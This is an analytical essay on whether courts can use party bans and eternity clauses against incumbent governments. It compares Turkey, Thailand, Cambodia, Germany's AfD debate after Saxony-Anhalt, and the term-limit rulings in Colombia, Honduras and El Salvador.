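No German court has had to decide whether to ban a party in national government. In 2008, Turkey's governing party survived a ban case by one vote, and a Thai court dissolved Thailand's governing party. Courts can therefore use party bans against governments as well as challengers, though banning a governing party might still do little for democracy.

### Turkey's case against the AKP

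In July 2007 Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party (AKP) won 47 percent of the vote and a large majority in parliament. The following March Abdurrahman Yalçınkaya, the chief prosecutor at Turkey's highest appeals court, asked the Constitutional Court to close the party. He needed nobody's permission, so the AKP had no say in whether the case began, even though it controlled the cabinet and parliament. Turkey's president appoints the chief prosecutor from candidates nominated by the appeals court's judges, and Yalçınkaya was appointed by Ahmet Necdet Sezer, a firmly secularist president who had since left office.

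Yalçınkaya accused the AKP of having become a center of activities against secularism, a principle that the Turkish constitution protects from amendment. Much of his evidence was speeches, but he also relied on a February 2008 constitutional amendment meant to let women wear headscarves at universities. He asked the Court to bar 71 people from party politics for five years, including Erdoğan and Abdullah Gül, who had succeeded Sezer as president.

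The Court ruled on July 30, 2008. Ten of the eleven judges agreed that the AKP had become such a center, and six voted to close it, one short of the seven needed for a three-fifths majority. Four judges wanted only to cut the party's state funding, and Haşim Kılıç, the Court's president, opposed any penalty. The AKP lost half of its state funding for the year and stayed in government.

The seven-vote threshold dated only from 2001. Until then the constitution required a simple majority, so the same six votes would have closed the party. Kouroutakis dates the milder penalty, cutting state aid, to 2001 as well, and describes it as a softer supplement to Turkey's traditional model. The penalty's effect on the AKP is hard to detect. Kılıç called the ruling a serious warning, but the party won almost 50 percent of the vote at the next parliamentary election, in 2011.

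The consequences for the Court were larger. In 2010 the government proposed requiring a parliamentary committee's permission to start any closure case. That amendment fell three votes short in parliament, but voters approved the rest of the package in a referendum that year. The approved amendments enlarged the Court from eleven regular members to seventeen and raised the majority for closing a party to two thirds. The president had previously appointed all the judges, mostly from other bodies' nominees. Now parliament, where the AKP had a majority, would choose three, and the president would appoint the other fourteen. The president at the time was Gül, one of the 71 people the prosecutor had wanted to bar.

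The government had other motives besides the closure case. The Court had struck down the headscarf amendment, and in 2007 it had obstructed Gül's election as president. Still, when judges try to close a governing party and fail, the party stays in office with a strong reason to replace them.

An earlier case gives some reason to doubt that one more vote would have changed Turkey's later history. In May 1997 another chief prosecutor began proceedings against the Islamist Welfare Party while its leader, Necmettin Erbakan, was prime minister. The generals pressed Erbakan into resigning a month later, and the Constitutional Court dissolved the party in January 1998. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban in 2003, reasoning in part that a state need not wait until a party has taken power and begun to carry out its plans. By then the Turkish court had also closed Welfare's successor,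 the Virtue Party, and Erdoğan and other former members of the two parties had founded the AKP and won a national election. If the Constitutional Court had closed the AKP too, most of its legislators would have kept their seats and could have regrouped under another name within weeks.

### Thailand's dissolution of the People's Power Party

The army overthrew Thailand's prime minister, Thaksin Shinawatra, in 2006, and a tribunal dissolved his party in 2007. Its successor, the People's Power Party, won 233 of 480 seats in the election that December and formed a coalition government. In September 2008 the Constitutional Court removed the new prime minister, Samak Sundaravej, because he had accepted payment for hosting a television cooking show while in office. Thaksin's brother-in-law, Somchai Wongsawat, succeeded Samak.

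On December 2, 2008, the Court unanimously dissolved the party and two of its coalition partners for vote-buying. Another court had found that Yongyut Tiyapairat, a member of the party's executive committee, had bribed local officials during the campaign. Thailand's 2007 constitution, drafted by a body the generals had appointed, treated such an offense by one executive as an attempt by the whole party to gain power unconstitutionally. The Court also barred the executives of all three parties from politics for five years, and Somchai immediately lost his office. Protesters who wanted the government gone had occupied Bangkok's main airport for a week, and they left after the ruling.

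Most of the party's legislators moved to a new party, Pheu Thai, which its allies had already set up. But one faction defected, and two weeks after the ban parliament elected Abhisit Vejjajiva, the leader of the opposition Democrat Party, as prime minister. The ban thus changed the government without an election, but voters still preferred Thaksin's allies, and in 2011 they gave Pheu Thai an outright majority under his sister, Yingluck Shinawatra.

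The Thai case counters several of the critics' premises about how a ban would work in practice. Proceedings started, the judges were independent of the government, and officials carried out the judgment. But the judges' independence from the government did not guarantee impartiality. They were applying a constitution that came from people who had overthrown the same movement by force, and courts had already dissolved the movement's first party.

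### Defending democracy or overruling voters

A court deciding whether to ban a party can mistakenly tolerate one that would destroy democracy or ban one that would not. Botelho and Garoupa (2023), in *Regulating Parties by Constitutional Rules in Liberal Democracies*, argue that constitutions try to balance these errors by combining controls before a party competes, such as registration rules, with controls afterward, such as dissolution. Both errors are more serious when the party already governs, because tolerating it leaves it in control of the state and banning it cancels an election result.

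The indictment against the AKP was about religion in public life, and the six Turkish judges who voted for closure did not find executive aggrandizement. A headscarf rule does not make a government harder to vote out. Most of the steps that did came later, and in 2008 the party was still carrying out reforms for membership of the European Union. With hindsight, the six judges may still have been right to distrust it, since Laebens counts Turkey among the countries where an incumbent took over completely.

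In Thailand the charge at least concerned elections. A court protects voters when it annuls a result obtained by vote-buying, so the charge would have justified a new vote in the affected district and a penalty for Yongyut. Dissolving three parties and unseating a government for what a few of their executives had done is much harder to justify. The Thai ruling looks more like an unelected institution overruling voters than the Turkish one does, partly because the Turkish court did not dissolve the governing party. That difference owed much to the rule requiring seven votes for dissolution, since a majority of the Turkish judges wanted to dissolve the party.

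Neither court, therefore, considered banning a party for weakening the checks on its own power. The cases show that prosecutors and judges can use a ban against a governing party when they belong to a rival part of the state. But by the time a government has greatly weakened the checks on its power, it has usually already neutralized that rival.

### The same tool in the government's hands

Hun Sen had been prime minister of Cambodia since 1985. In 2013 the opposition Cambodia National Rescue Party won 55 of the 123 seats in parliament, and in June 2017 it won about 44 percent of the vote in local elections. That year the government used its majority to amend the law on political parties so that a court could dissolve a party for endangering national security. In September police arrested the opposition's leader, Kem Sokha, and prosecutors charged him with treason. The Interior Ministry then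 asked the Supreme Court to dissolve his party.

The Court dissolved the party on November 16, 2017, and barred 118 of its senior members from politics for five years. The presiding judge, Dith Munty, belonged to the leadership of Hun Sen's party. Smaller parties received the dissolved party's seats in parliament, and in July 2018 Hun Sen's party won all 125 seats. On paper the procedure had the usual elements of a party ban, including a statute, an application and a judgment by the country's highest court, but the government supplied all of them.

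Turkey's later case against the Peoples' Democratic Party (HDP), the main pro-Kurdish party and the third largest in parliament, shows how institutions that once threatened a governing party can later be used against its opponents. Devlet Bahçeli, the leader of the Nationalist Movement Party and Erdoğan's ally, demanded the HDP's closure and threatened to seek it himself if the prosecutor did not act. The chief prosecutor, Bekir Şahin, filed the case in March 2021. Şahin held the office from which Yalçınkaya had prosecuted the AKP, but he had been appointed by President Erdoğan.

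Şahin accused the HDP of working with the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group that Turkey and several other countries list as a terrorist organization. He asked the Constitutional Court to bar 687 politicians from politics for five years. The HDP replied that the contacts held against it were largely peace efforts made during talks between 2013 and 2015. Although the governing alliance wanted the case to proceed, the Court sent the first indictment back within two weeks because of procedural defects. Bahçeli then called for the Court itself to be closed. In June the Court accepted a second indictment, which ran to 850 pages and named 451 politicians.

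The Court refused to postpone the HDP's hearing until after the May 2023 election, but it had still not ruled when Turkey voted. The HDP, a large opposition party, ran its candidates under the name of a small green party because the pending case could have removed it from the ballot. It later moved its activities to another successor.

A serious link to an armed group is a better reason for a ban than a headscarf rule, and the problem does not depend on the HDP being blameless. Between 2008 and 2021, the power to start a case passed from someone outside the government's control to someone the president had chosen, even though the written rule had become more protective by requiring two thirds of the judges to approve a closure. This is a reason to be wary of making bans easier in order to reach incumbents, because the law stays in force after they take over the offices that apply it.

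### Saxony-Anhalt and partial incumbency

Turkey and Thailand tried to ban parties that governed the whole country. In a federation, a party can govern one part while its opponents govern the rest. On December 8, 2026, Saxony-Anhalt's parliament elected the AfD's Ulrich Siegmund as head of the state's government. He is the first member of a far-right party to lead a German state since the Second World War. The AfD had won 43.8 percent of the vote in September and holds 39 of the 83 seats, according to Xinhua's *AfD wins first German state premiership in Saxony-Anhalt* (2026). His government will therefore need votes from other parties to pass laws. In the secret ballot, Siegmund fell one vote short in the first round and received 44 votes in the second, so at least five members of other parties must have voted for him.

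On the same day, ten of Germany's sixteen states called for a joint working group of federal and state officials to examine a ban on the AfD, or lesser steps such as excluding it from state funding. Hamburg's leaders, who had started the initiative, called the timing a coincidence. Until then, none of the three bodies that can apply for a ban had shown any concrete intention of doing so (Schipkowski, *Initiative für AfD-Verbot*, 2026). The Bundesrat is due to take up the proposal on December 18, and people in Berlin's government expect results by November 2027 (Ostfriesen-Zeitung, *Bundesrat*, 2026).

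The ten states have 42 of the Bundesrat's 69 votes, seven more than they need. This majority formed quickly. Deutschlandfunk's *PRÜF* (2026), a report on demonstrations for a review in October, quotes the sociologist Gerald Knaus as counting three votes still missing. But voting to examine a ban does not commit a state to seeking one. North Rhine-Westphalia, which has six votes, joined the initiative while its premier, Hendrik Wüst, warned against haste. If it refused to support an application for a ban, the other nine would have 36 votes and would lose their majority if any one of them also refused.

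The other two routes look less promising. The federal interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, is skeptical, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz's Christian Democratic Union (CDU) is divided. *Initiative mehrerer Länder* (Knauth, 2026) reports that the Left party wants an application, while the Social Democrats and Greens want to examine the evidence first. The Greens' leader in the Bundestag, Britta Haßelmann, has proposed that individual members of parliament from several parties start a review together.

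#### The case for applying

Hamburg's mayor, Peter Tschentscher, argues that there are many indications that the AfD's aims and its followers' conduct are unconstitutional. If the evidence supports him, the federal bodies can turn to a constitutional court that the AfD did not appoint, an option Turkey's opposition lacked after 2010. They may not always have that option. Tim Klüssendorf, the Social Democrats' general secretary, warns that the party may one day sweep away those who expect to beat it by argument alone.

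The NPD escaped a ban because it was too small, but the AfD is too large for that to protect it. Saxony-Anhalt also gives the AfD's opponents a chance to gather better evidence without first letting the party govern the whole country. An AfD government in the state will appoint officials, draft laws and give orders to the police, and a court could consider all of that as conduct of the party's adherents. But a cautious party would know this and might behave well in state government until it had won nationally.

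Waiting also makes evidence harder to collect. The state's domestic intelligence agency, which classifies the AfD's branch there as extremist, is part of the interior ministry and now answers to an AfD-led government. In the second NPD case, the Bundesrat relied on assurances from interior ministers across Germany that no state informants remained in the party's leadership. An AfD minister could refuse to give such an assurance about the AfD, or find out who the informants are. It is unclear whether the Court would let one uncooperative state defeat a case, but the first NPD case collapsed over informants.

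#### The case against applying

Boris Rhein, the CDU premier of Hesse, thinks an application to ban the AfD would probably fail and wants to wait for the administrative court in Cologne to rule. In May 2025 the federal domestic intelligence agency classified the whole party as a confirmed right-wing extremist organization. The AfD sued, and in February 2026 the Cologne court largely granted its request for interim relief. The main hearing is due to begin in March 2027. The case has no formal bearing on a ban, which a different court would decide under a different legal test. But the state will struggle to persuade six of eight constitutional judges to dissolve the party if it cannot defend the classification.

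Thorsten Frei, who leads the CDU and its Bavarian sister party in the Bundestag, fears that a well-meant application to ban the AfD could achieve the opposite of its purpose. A failed case would let the AfD campaign as a party whose constitutionality the highest court had upheld. Botelho and Garoupa note that even after a successful ban, the party may become more radical, its supporters may treat it as a martyr, or it may return under another name.

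Wüst raises a different objection, insisting that a ban must not be the response to the election of an AfD premier. Merz has also stressed that both the state election and the vote in parliament were legally sound. If the federal institutions applied for a ban because the AfD won, they would confirm its claim that the other parties use the law to keep it out of office. This objection is strong against an application made in December 2026 but weaker against one based on a year of evidence, so the slow working group would answer it better than an immediate application.

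But a slow procedure also has drawbacks. The second NPD case took just over three years. If an application followed the working group's results in early 2028 and the Court took as long again, it would rule in early 2031. By then Germany would have held the federal election due by 2029, and the five-year term of Siegmund's parliament would be almost over. An application by the Bundesrat would at least not depend directly on who won the federal election, because its members come from the state governments.

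A successful ban could also empty 39 of the 83 seats in Saxony-Anhalt's parliament and leave the largest group of the state's voters without the representatives they chose. When the Constitutional Court banned the Socialist Reich Party in 1952, it ruled that the party's legislators lost their seats. The constitution's article on party bans does not remove a state premier, but the remaining legislators could elect another.

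Before the election, Felor Badenberg, Berlin's justice minister and a CDU member, saw no chance of banning the federal party but thought action against individual state branches possible, according to *Badenberg hält AfD-Verbotsverfahren in Sachsen-Anhalt für möglich* (2026). The law allows the Court to limit a ban to an organizationally independent part of a party. A limited ban would apply where the evidence is probably strongest and spare AfD voters elsewhere, but it would target the only branch that leads a government, which Wüst says a ban must not do.

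On balance, the working group seems the right step. It commits nobody to applying for a ban, and it can investigate the main unknown, which is whether the evidence would persuade the Constitutional Court. The fallback of cutting the AfD's funding is less useful than it looks, because it would require similar proof about the party's aims and a similar penalty had little effect on the AKP.

### Parties that escape the legal tests

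Evidence about a party can be in doubt even when the party is large and closely watched, because the party may moderate what it says in public. Daly and Jones (2024), in *Parties versus Democracy*, a chapter in a volume edited by Ginsburg, Huq and Khaitan, use the term "far-right lite" for parties between the mainstream and the openly anti-democratic fringe. These parties remove direct challenges to democracy from their platforms and phrase hostile views of minorities in more respectable language. Daly and Jones place the AfD, India's BJP, Poland's Law and Justice and France's National Front in this group.

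They argue that the AfD has two wings, which present different versions of the party to voters. One describes opposition to immigration as common sense, while the other talks of an invasion by foreigners. When a statement from the second wing causes outrage, someone from the first contradicts it. A court trying to determine the party's aims must then decide which wing's statements are authoritative. Kouroutakis adopts the term "frontstage moderation" for softening the public message while keeping radical elements behind the scenes, and he thinks it has helped the AfD avoid a ban.

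European guidelines make the problem worse. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, holds that the activities of individual members, even leaders, do not justify dissolving a party unless one of its official bodies was responsible. The rule protects parties from being punished for what members do on their own, but it also gives a careful party a reason to keep its resolutions bland and leave extreme statements to individual speakers. German law is stricter with parties because a court may consider how followers behave as well as what the party's program says, but the court must still attribute that behavior to the party.

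Daly and Jones, like Capoccia, doubt that acting early solves the problem, since the threat may become visible only once the party is in office. Fidesz grew out of a liberal student movement, and Law and Justice had roots in Solidarity, which helped end Communist rule in Poland. In other cases an outsider captures an established party. Dissolving that party would leave millions of moderate voters without their party because of one leader, and in a two-party system it would destroy electoral competition. It is also not always possible to tell who holds power from who holds formal office. Jarosław Kaczyński dominated Polish politics for years as leader of Law and Justice without sitting in the cabinet.

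Daly and Jones conclude that the AfD hardly fits the established tests, but the party's ambiguity is a matter of degree and can fade. German authorities have since classified several of its state branches as extremist, and the Cologne court's interim decision shows only that judges disagree with the agencies about the strength of the case against the federal party. A party with many factions also has trouble controlling which of them prevails. Daly and Jones do explain why such a case takes years of compiling speeches, chat messages and appointments, whereas the Socialist Reich Party's open ties to Nazism made the 1952 case comparatively easy.

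They do not want to solve this by giving courts wider powers over parties, because a packed court would use those powers against the opposition. They prefer several institutions to share the task and look mainly to measures outside party law, including stronger rights for opposition parties in parliament and special majorities for changing electoral rules.

### Relying on the electoral system

Kouroutakis would defend democracy through electoral rules instead of party bans, an approach he calls strategic democracy. He reasons that extreme parties tend to have more opponents than supporters, so an electoral system can help defeat them by encouraging people to vote for the acceptable candidate with the best chance of beating the extremist. Such a system treats all parties alike, doesn't require judges to examine anyone's ideas, and leaves the decision with voters.

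Kouroutakis's best example is France. In 1986, under proportional representation, the National Front won 9.65 percent of the vote and 35 seats in parliament. For the 1988 election the government brought back two-round voting, which lets voters unite against a candidate they dislike. The party won 9.66 percent but only one seat. Kouroutakis finds no sign that the government changed the rules to contain the extreme right; it was more likely pursuing its own advantage.

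Ranked ballots work in a similar way, and so do small districts under proportional representation. In a district with *m* seats, a party is sure of a seat only if it wins more than 1/(*m* + 1) of the vote. That threshold is 25 percent with three seats and 10 percent with nine, so a party with 15 percent support can expect to win at least one seat in the nine-seat district but none in the three-seat one.

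All of this works against parties with many opponents and modest support. In Saxony-Anhalt, the AfD won 43.8 percent of the vote, and the next-largest party, the CDU, has 15 of the 83 seats. If every seat had been filled by simple plurality in a single-member district, the AfD would almost certainly have won a large majority unless its rivals had agreed on joint candidates. The existing, largely proportional system did not give it one.

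Two-round voting would have given the AfD's rivals another chance to combine, but they failed to do so in the election of the premier. The CDU, the Social Democrats and the Greens, which together have 31 seats, all backed Tamara Zieschang of the CDU, but she received 25 votes in the decisive round. The Left voted for its own candidate, and five members abstained. If professional politicians with full information could not unite against the AfD, ordinary voters might not either.

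Van der Meer and Rijpkema (2022), in *Militant Democracy and the Minority to Majority Effect*, reach a conclusion almost opposite to Kouroutakis's. They worry less about small extreme parties entering parliament than about rules that turn a minority of votes into control of the state. A party that governs alone can pack courts and rewrite electoral law without a coalition partner's consent. It also has more reason to do so, since it could lose all its power under the same rules at the next election.

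Electoral rules can give a party a much larger share of seats than of votes. Turkey had a 10 percent threshold, a kind of rule that is supposed to keep extreme parties out. In 2002, 46 percent of votes went to parties that the threshold excluded, and the AKP won 66 percent of the seats with 34 percent of the vote. Six years later, judges came within one vote of closing the AKP, whose dominance the electoral system had helped to create. In Hungary, Fidesz and its ally won two thirds of the seats with 53 percent of the vote in 2010. They then rewrote the electoral law, and four years later they won two thirds again with about 45 percent of the vote.

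Van der Meer and Rijpkema do not claim that electoral rules alone determine whether a government dismantles democracy. British governments have often ruled alone with a minority of the vote without doing so, while Nicaragua's Daniel Ortega dismantled democracy although his party began with only 39 percent of the seats. Evidence is also mixed on whether electoral design can replace party bans. Kouroutakis cites a finding by the legal scholar Rivka Weill that 94.5 percent of countries with proportional representation have a party ban or an eternity clause, compared with 55.5 percent of those with majoritarian systems. This suggests that countries treat majoritarian elections as an alternative to such legal protections. But Botelho and Garoupa, who studied 37 liberal democracies, found no statistically significant link between how strictly a country regulates its parties and whether its electoral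 system is proportional.

Once a party holds office, strategic democracy as Kouroutakis describes it can help or hinder efforts to remove it. Plurality voting may let a united opposition defeat the government with a modest swing, but it helps the incumbent if the opposition is divided. Poland shows how much can depend on which parties clear the electoral threshold. In 2015 several parties narrowly missed it, and Law and Justice won a majority of seats with 37.6 percent of the vote. In 2023 Law and Justice again came first, with about 35 percent, but its main opponents cleared the threshold on three separate lists and together won a majority, without having to agree on joint candidates for the lower house.

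Adopting such rules before an aggrandizing party wins would be sensible, but the parties able to adopt them have usually just benefited from the old ones. Tony Blair in Britain and Justin Trudeau in Canada both promised electoral reform and dropped it after winning. New Zealand is one of the few countries to have given up a majoritarian system. An incumbent bent on keeping power has more reason than Blair or Trudeau to tamper with the rules, and in many countries it can do so by ordinary legislation.

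## What eternity clauses stop and what they leave open

A government may want things that normally require a constitutional amendment, such as another term for the president. Eternity clauses apply to such amendments. On Dreier's distinction, a clause such as Germany's Article 79(3) restrains people who already hold power. Critics sometimes group these clauses with party bans as tools against challengers, but a challenger has no majority with which to amend a constitution. People in power can still gain a great deal without an amendment. For example, they can often change electoral rules by ordinary legislation.

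### Gaining power without an amendment

Between 2015 and 2019, Poland's Law and Justice party turned an independent judiciary into a supporter of the government and brought prosecutors, the civil service and much of the news media under its political control. Rogers and Bisarya point out in *Constitutional Design After Backsliding* that the party did this with a simple majority and without amending the constitution. An eternity clause, which bars certain amendments, would therefore not have applied.

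Rogers and Bisarya sort the methods of such governments into twelve groups, and many of the methods need only a statute, an appointment or a decision about whom to prosecute. A government can lower the judges' retirement age to create vacancies. It can set up a new agency that duplicates an independent one, then severely cut the older agency's funding. It can pass laws too fast for the opposition to respond. In the first hundred days of the term Robert Fico began as Slovakia's prime minister in 2023, parliament used fast-track procedures for more than 72 percent of the bills it passed, including one that abolished the special prosecutor's office.

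The United States has one of the world's hardest constitutions to amend, but Dixon and Landau (2018), in *Tiered Constitutional Design*, call it foolish to expect that difficulty to prevent every form of democratic erosion. Congress could use ordinary statutes to abolish the lower federal courts, add seats to the Supreme Court, restrict the cases it hears or cut the judiciary's budget. A government can also erode democracy without changing any legal text, for example when a minister leaves a watchdog's post vacant or an agency stops enforcing a law against the government's friends.

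Incumbents still seek amendments because some constitutional rules leave little room for interpretation. A limit of two four-year terms is much harder to reinterpret than a principle such as the separation of powers. Leaders in Venezuela, Ecuador, Colombia, Bolivia, Nicaragua and Honduras have sought constitutional changes to lengthen or remove presidential term limits. Amendments also let a dominant party restructure the state openly. In Zimbabwe in the 1980s, Robert Mugabe's party used them to abolish the Senate and the office of prime minister, create an executive presidency and give the president more control over judicial appointments.

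### Abusive constitutionalism and implied limits

In *Abusive Constitutionalism*, Landau (2013) named this practice and defined it as the use of constitutional amendment or replacement to make a country significantly less democratic. His examples include Hungary, Egypt and Venezuela. The leaders keep holding elections, but they make themselves hard to remove and they pack or disable the courts. Landau doubted that existing defenses would do much to stop this, because he thought would-be authoritarians could easily avoid some of them, and others, including German-style militant democracy, were hard to use against it.

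One defense is the doctrine of unconstitutional constitutional amendments, which lets a court strike down an amendment because of its content even if the legislature followed the correct procedure. Where the constitution contains an eternity clause, judges can enforce its text. In some countries, judges have enforced limits that the constitution does not state.

India's constitution lets parliament amend it and lists no forbidden subjects, but in *Bharati v. Kerala* (1973) the Supreme Court held, by seven votes to six, that a power to amend the constitution does not include a power to destroy its "basic structure". Colombia's constitution goes further and allows the Constitutional Court to review amendments only for procedural errors. The court reasoned that Congress may amend the constitution but has no authority to replace it, and that acting without authority is a procedural error. The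 argument is ingenious, but a skeptic could fairly say it turns a narrow power of review into a broad one.

Landau, Dixon and Roznai (2019), in *From an unconstitutional constitutional amendment to an unconstitutional constitution*, call the doctrine a highly successful but still controversial export. Some courts have refused to adopt it. In 2011 opponents of Viktor Orbán's government asked Hungary's Constitutional Court to strike down an amendment that removed much of the Court's power to review tax and budget laws. Orbán's party, Fidesz, had not yet chosen most of the judges. The judges accepted that limits on the amending power might exist, but held that identifying them was generally beyond the Court's authority, and noted that the constitution had no eternity clause. Dixon and Landau think the judges might have been more willing to act if the text had given them clearer authority, which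 an explicit eternity clause provides and an implied one does not.

### India and Colombia

In June 1975 a court in Allahabad annulled Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election to parliament for campaign offenses and barred her from elected office for six years. Later that month her government declared a state of emergency and jailed many opposition leaders. In August parliament amended the constitution to remove disputes over a prime minister's election from the ordinary courts and to declare Gandhi's election valid. In November the Supreme Court struck down the clause that protected her.

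The judges were under pressure. After the 1973 ruling, Gandhi had broken the convention of promotion by seniority, passing over three judges from the majority to choose a new chief justice. Four of the five judges who heard her case in 1975, including that chief justice, had been in the minority in 1973. The panel still ruled against the amendment, which suggests that once a court has adopted a doctrine, it can constrain even judges who opposed it.

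But Gandhi kept her seat, because Parliament had also retroactively rewritten the election statute so that her conduct was no longer an offense, and the same judges upheld the statute and her election. An ordinary law gave her what the amendment was meant to give her, so the 1975 judgment is a success for the doctrine but a weak example of stopping an incumbent. In 1976 the Court held that people detained during the emergency could not challenge their detention. The emergency continued until March 1977, when Gandhi lost a general election.

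Colombia is a better example. Álvaro Uribe, who became president in 2002, obtained an amendment that let him serve a second term, and the Constitutional Court upheld it in 2005. His supporters then proposed a referendum on a third term. The Court blocked the referendum on February 26, 2010, by seven votes to two. It found irregularities in how the referendum had been proposed, and it also held that a third consecutive term would replace basic principles of the constitution.

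The president helps choose members of several bodies that are supposed to check him, including the Constitutional Court and the prosecutor's office. The judges reasoned that a president in office for twelve years would probably come to control almost all of these bodies. He would also have a large advantage over any challenger in visibility and patronage. The judges surveyed other countries and found that pure presidential systems very rarely allow more than two four-year terms. Their reasoning resembles the study of executive aggrandizement more than the usual review of a single measure, since they considered what one change would do to all the other checks.

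Uribe accepted the ruling and did not run. Dixon and Landau attribute the outcome partly to politics, since Uribe was popular but depended on a diverse coalition, and the Court had a long record of activism. The opposition in Congress had also spent years slowing his proposals. In one case that Rogers and Bisarya cite, public support for a referendum fell from 81 to 46 percent while the opposition delayed it.

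### Nicaragua, Honduras and El Salvador

Daniel Ortega used the doctrine for the opposite purpose. In 2009 Nicaragua's legislature refused to change the constitution's presidential term limits, so he asked the Supreme Court to hold that the limits were an unconstitutional amendment. The panel that heard the case met at night without three of its six members, who had not received an invitation. Three pro-government judges took their places, and the panel ruled for Ortega.

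Honduras had a stronger rule. Its 1982 constitution limited presidents to one term and forbade any amendment of that limit. According to the political scientist Marsteintredet, another article allowed people to be stripped of their citizenship for promoting re-election. The ban had already played a part in a crisis in 2009, when President Manuel Zelaya planned a nonbinding poll on whether to replace the constitution. His opponents said his real aim was to stay in office, which he never stated, and the army removed him in a coup. The clause gave his opponents a common cause, but it may also have made the conflict worse because the constitution offered no agreed way to change the rule.

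In December 2012 the Honduran Congress, then led by Juan Orlando Hernández, dismissed four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber. Hernández became the country's president in 2014. On April 22, 2015, the reconstituted Chamber removed the presidential term limit and the provisions that protected it. Landau writes in *Honduras* (2015) that the country's presidential term limits had been among the world's strictest and that the ruling left it without any. Hernández won a second term in a disputed election in 2017.

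The Honduran Constitutional Chamber held that the presidential term limit violated other rights, including free expression and political participation, and it relied on international human rights treaties. It could not strike the limit down as an amendment, because the limit belonged to the original constitution. I-CONnect's *The Honduran Constitutional Chamber's Decision Erasing Presidential Term Limits* describes the ruling as using standard tools of democratic defense to undermine democracy. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights rejected the underlying idea in 2021, advising that presidents have no human right to indefinite re-election, but by then Hernández was near the end of his second term.

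El Salvador's 1983 constitution also prohibited amending the rule of alternation in the presidency. In February 2021 President Nayib Bukele's party, New Ideas, won 56 of the 84 seats in the Legislative Assembly. At its first session, on May 1, the new Assembly dismissed the attorney general and all five judges of the Constitutional Chamber, and installed replacements the same day. Four months later the new judges ruled that Bukele could run again.

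El Salvador's constitution disqualified anyone who had been president in the "immediately preceding" period. The judges counted back from the period in which a person becomes a candidate, not from the term the person seeks. For the 2024 election, the relevant period was therefore 2014 to 2019, before Bukele took office, so he could run. He won with about 85 percent of the vote. On July 31, 2025, the Assembly voted 57 to 3 to amend the constitution to allow indefinite re-election and lengthen presidential terms from five years to six. The constitution had forbidden such a change since 1983, but no independent court remained to enforce the ban.

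In *Abusive Judicial Review* (2020), Landau and Dixon had already argued that such rulings are not uncommon. They found courts that intentionally attacked the core of electoral democracy by removing term limits, banning opposition parties or disabling opposition-controlled legislatures.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Two questions account for much of the difference between these cases: whether the incumbent needed an amendment, and whether the court was still independent.

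| Case | Did the incumbent need an amendment? | Was the court independent? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 2015–2019 | No | At first | An eternity clause would not have applied |
| India, 1975 | Only in part, since a statute also protected Gandhi | Mostly, though under pressure | The Court struck down the amendment and upheld the statute |
| Colombia, 2010 | Yes | Yes | The Court stopped the referendum |
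| Hungary, 2011 | Yes | Mostly | The Court declined to imply a limit |
| Honduras, 2015 | Not once the judges had removed the limit | No | The president ran again |
| El Salvador, 2021 | Not once the judges had reinterpreted the limit | No | The president ran again, and an amendment followed in 2025 |

Capturing a court can remove the need for an amendment. Hernández and Bukele had no lawful way to amend their term limits, but they did not need one once the courts had ruled in their favor. Dixon and Landau wrote in 2018 that it was very hard to imagine judges achieving the same result as a formal change to a term limit, although they also described Nicaragua, where judges had done so. Honduras and El Salvador make their claim look too optimistic. Precise constitutional wording makes it more obvious when a judge evades it, which may deter an independent judge but does little to restrain one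 who is loyal to the incumbent.

Hungary shows that independence is not enough either, because judges must also believe they have the authority to strike down an amendment. And a ruling like Colombia's works only if the president obeys it.

The comparison cannot show how often eternity clauses succeed, because these cases are well known and scholars picked most of them for how they ended. The reasoning could also be circular, since people tend to call a court independent because it ruled against the government. Evidence from before each ruling reduces that risk. The Honduran Congress had replaced four of the five judges more than two years earlier, El Salvador's Assembly had replaced all five in a single day, and nothing similar had happened in Colombia.

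The cases also leave out governments that never proposed an amendment because they expected to lose in court. This deterrence could be the clauses' main benefit, but it is very hard to observe. Germany's Constitutional Court has never struck down an amendment under the eternity clause, which might mean that the clause deters legislators or that they have had little wish to violate it. The cases do support the narrower conclusion that an eternity clause gives independent judges a reason to stop an amendment but offers little protection once the government has chosen the judges.

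### The objection that judges gain a veto over voters

The Colombian judges blocked a referendum on a third term for Uribe, so voters could not decide the question directly. A democrat could reasonably ask why seven judges should have had that power. Unlike an ordinary ruling on a statute, a ruling under an eternity clause leaves a later majority no lawful way to overrule the court except through a new constitution. Rogers and Bisarya also worry that when courts repeatedly block popular measures, populist leaders can present themselves as the people's defenders against an elite.

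In *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy*, Silvia Suteu (2024) doubts that unamendability is the answer to democratic backsliding, or that populists and authoritarians in power can be kept from using it. She argues that drafters often adopt eternity clauses as part of a political bargain, and that the clauses can lock in one party's advantage or one definition of the nation. She thinks the danger of misuse is greatest in fragile democracies, which are also the most likely to adopt such clauses, but that it exists in stable democracies too because the clauses are blunt and their wording is open-ended.

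Turkey provides much of the evidence for Suteu's view. Its constitution makes secularism and territorial integrity unamendable. One study that Suteu cites counts 27 party bans there between 1961 and 2019, against Kurdish parties on the ground of territorial integrity and Islamist parties on the ground of secularism. In those cases, clauses that supposedly bind the state helped to exclude challengers. The Turkish Constitutional Court also used unamendable secularism against an incumbent, though not to protect elections, when it struck down the headscarf amendment in 2008. More than 400 of the 550 members of parliament had voted for that amendment, and the constitution allowed the Court to review amendments only for their form.

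Suteu also examines Czechia, where judges used unamendability to protect parliamentary mandates. In 2009 the main parties agreed to shorten parliament's term by a special constitutional act and hold an early election. One legislator challenged the act, and the Constitutional Court annulled it a month before the vote, citing the constitution's ban on changing the essential requirements of a democratic state. The early election was cancelled, and voters had to wait until May 2010.

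Even Germany's eternity clause can obstruct other parts of militant democracy. Some lawyers objected that the 2017 amendment on party funding violated the equality of parties, which they regarded as part of the unamendable principle of democracy. The Court has nevertheless applied the amendment.

These examples make the objection convincing against broad clauses, especially ones that protect a national identity or ideology. The objection is weaker against a clause that keeps the next election competitive. Colombian voters lost the chance to keep Uribe in office but could still choose his policies, and in 2010 they elected Juan Manuel Santos, who had been his defense minister. A term limit also applies to every president, whatever their views. If an incumbent has already tilted the contest, a referendum victory is weaker evidence of what voters would choose under fair conditions.

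Dixon and Landau would therefore limit special protection to a "democratic minimum core", the institutions and rights that a country needs for competitive elections. They advise judges to check their view of that core against the practice of other democracies, as the Colombian Court did. This check can help only if judges are trying to get the answer right. It would have helped in Turkey, since many democracies allow headscarves at universities, but not in Honduras, where the judges also cited international standards and reached an indefensible result.

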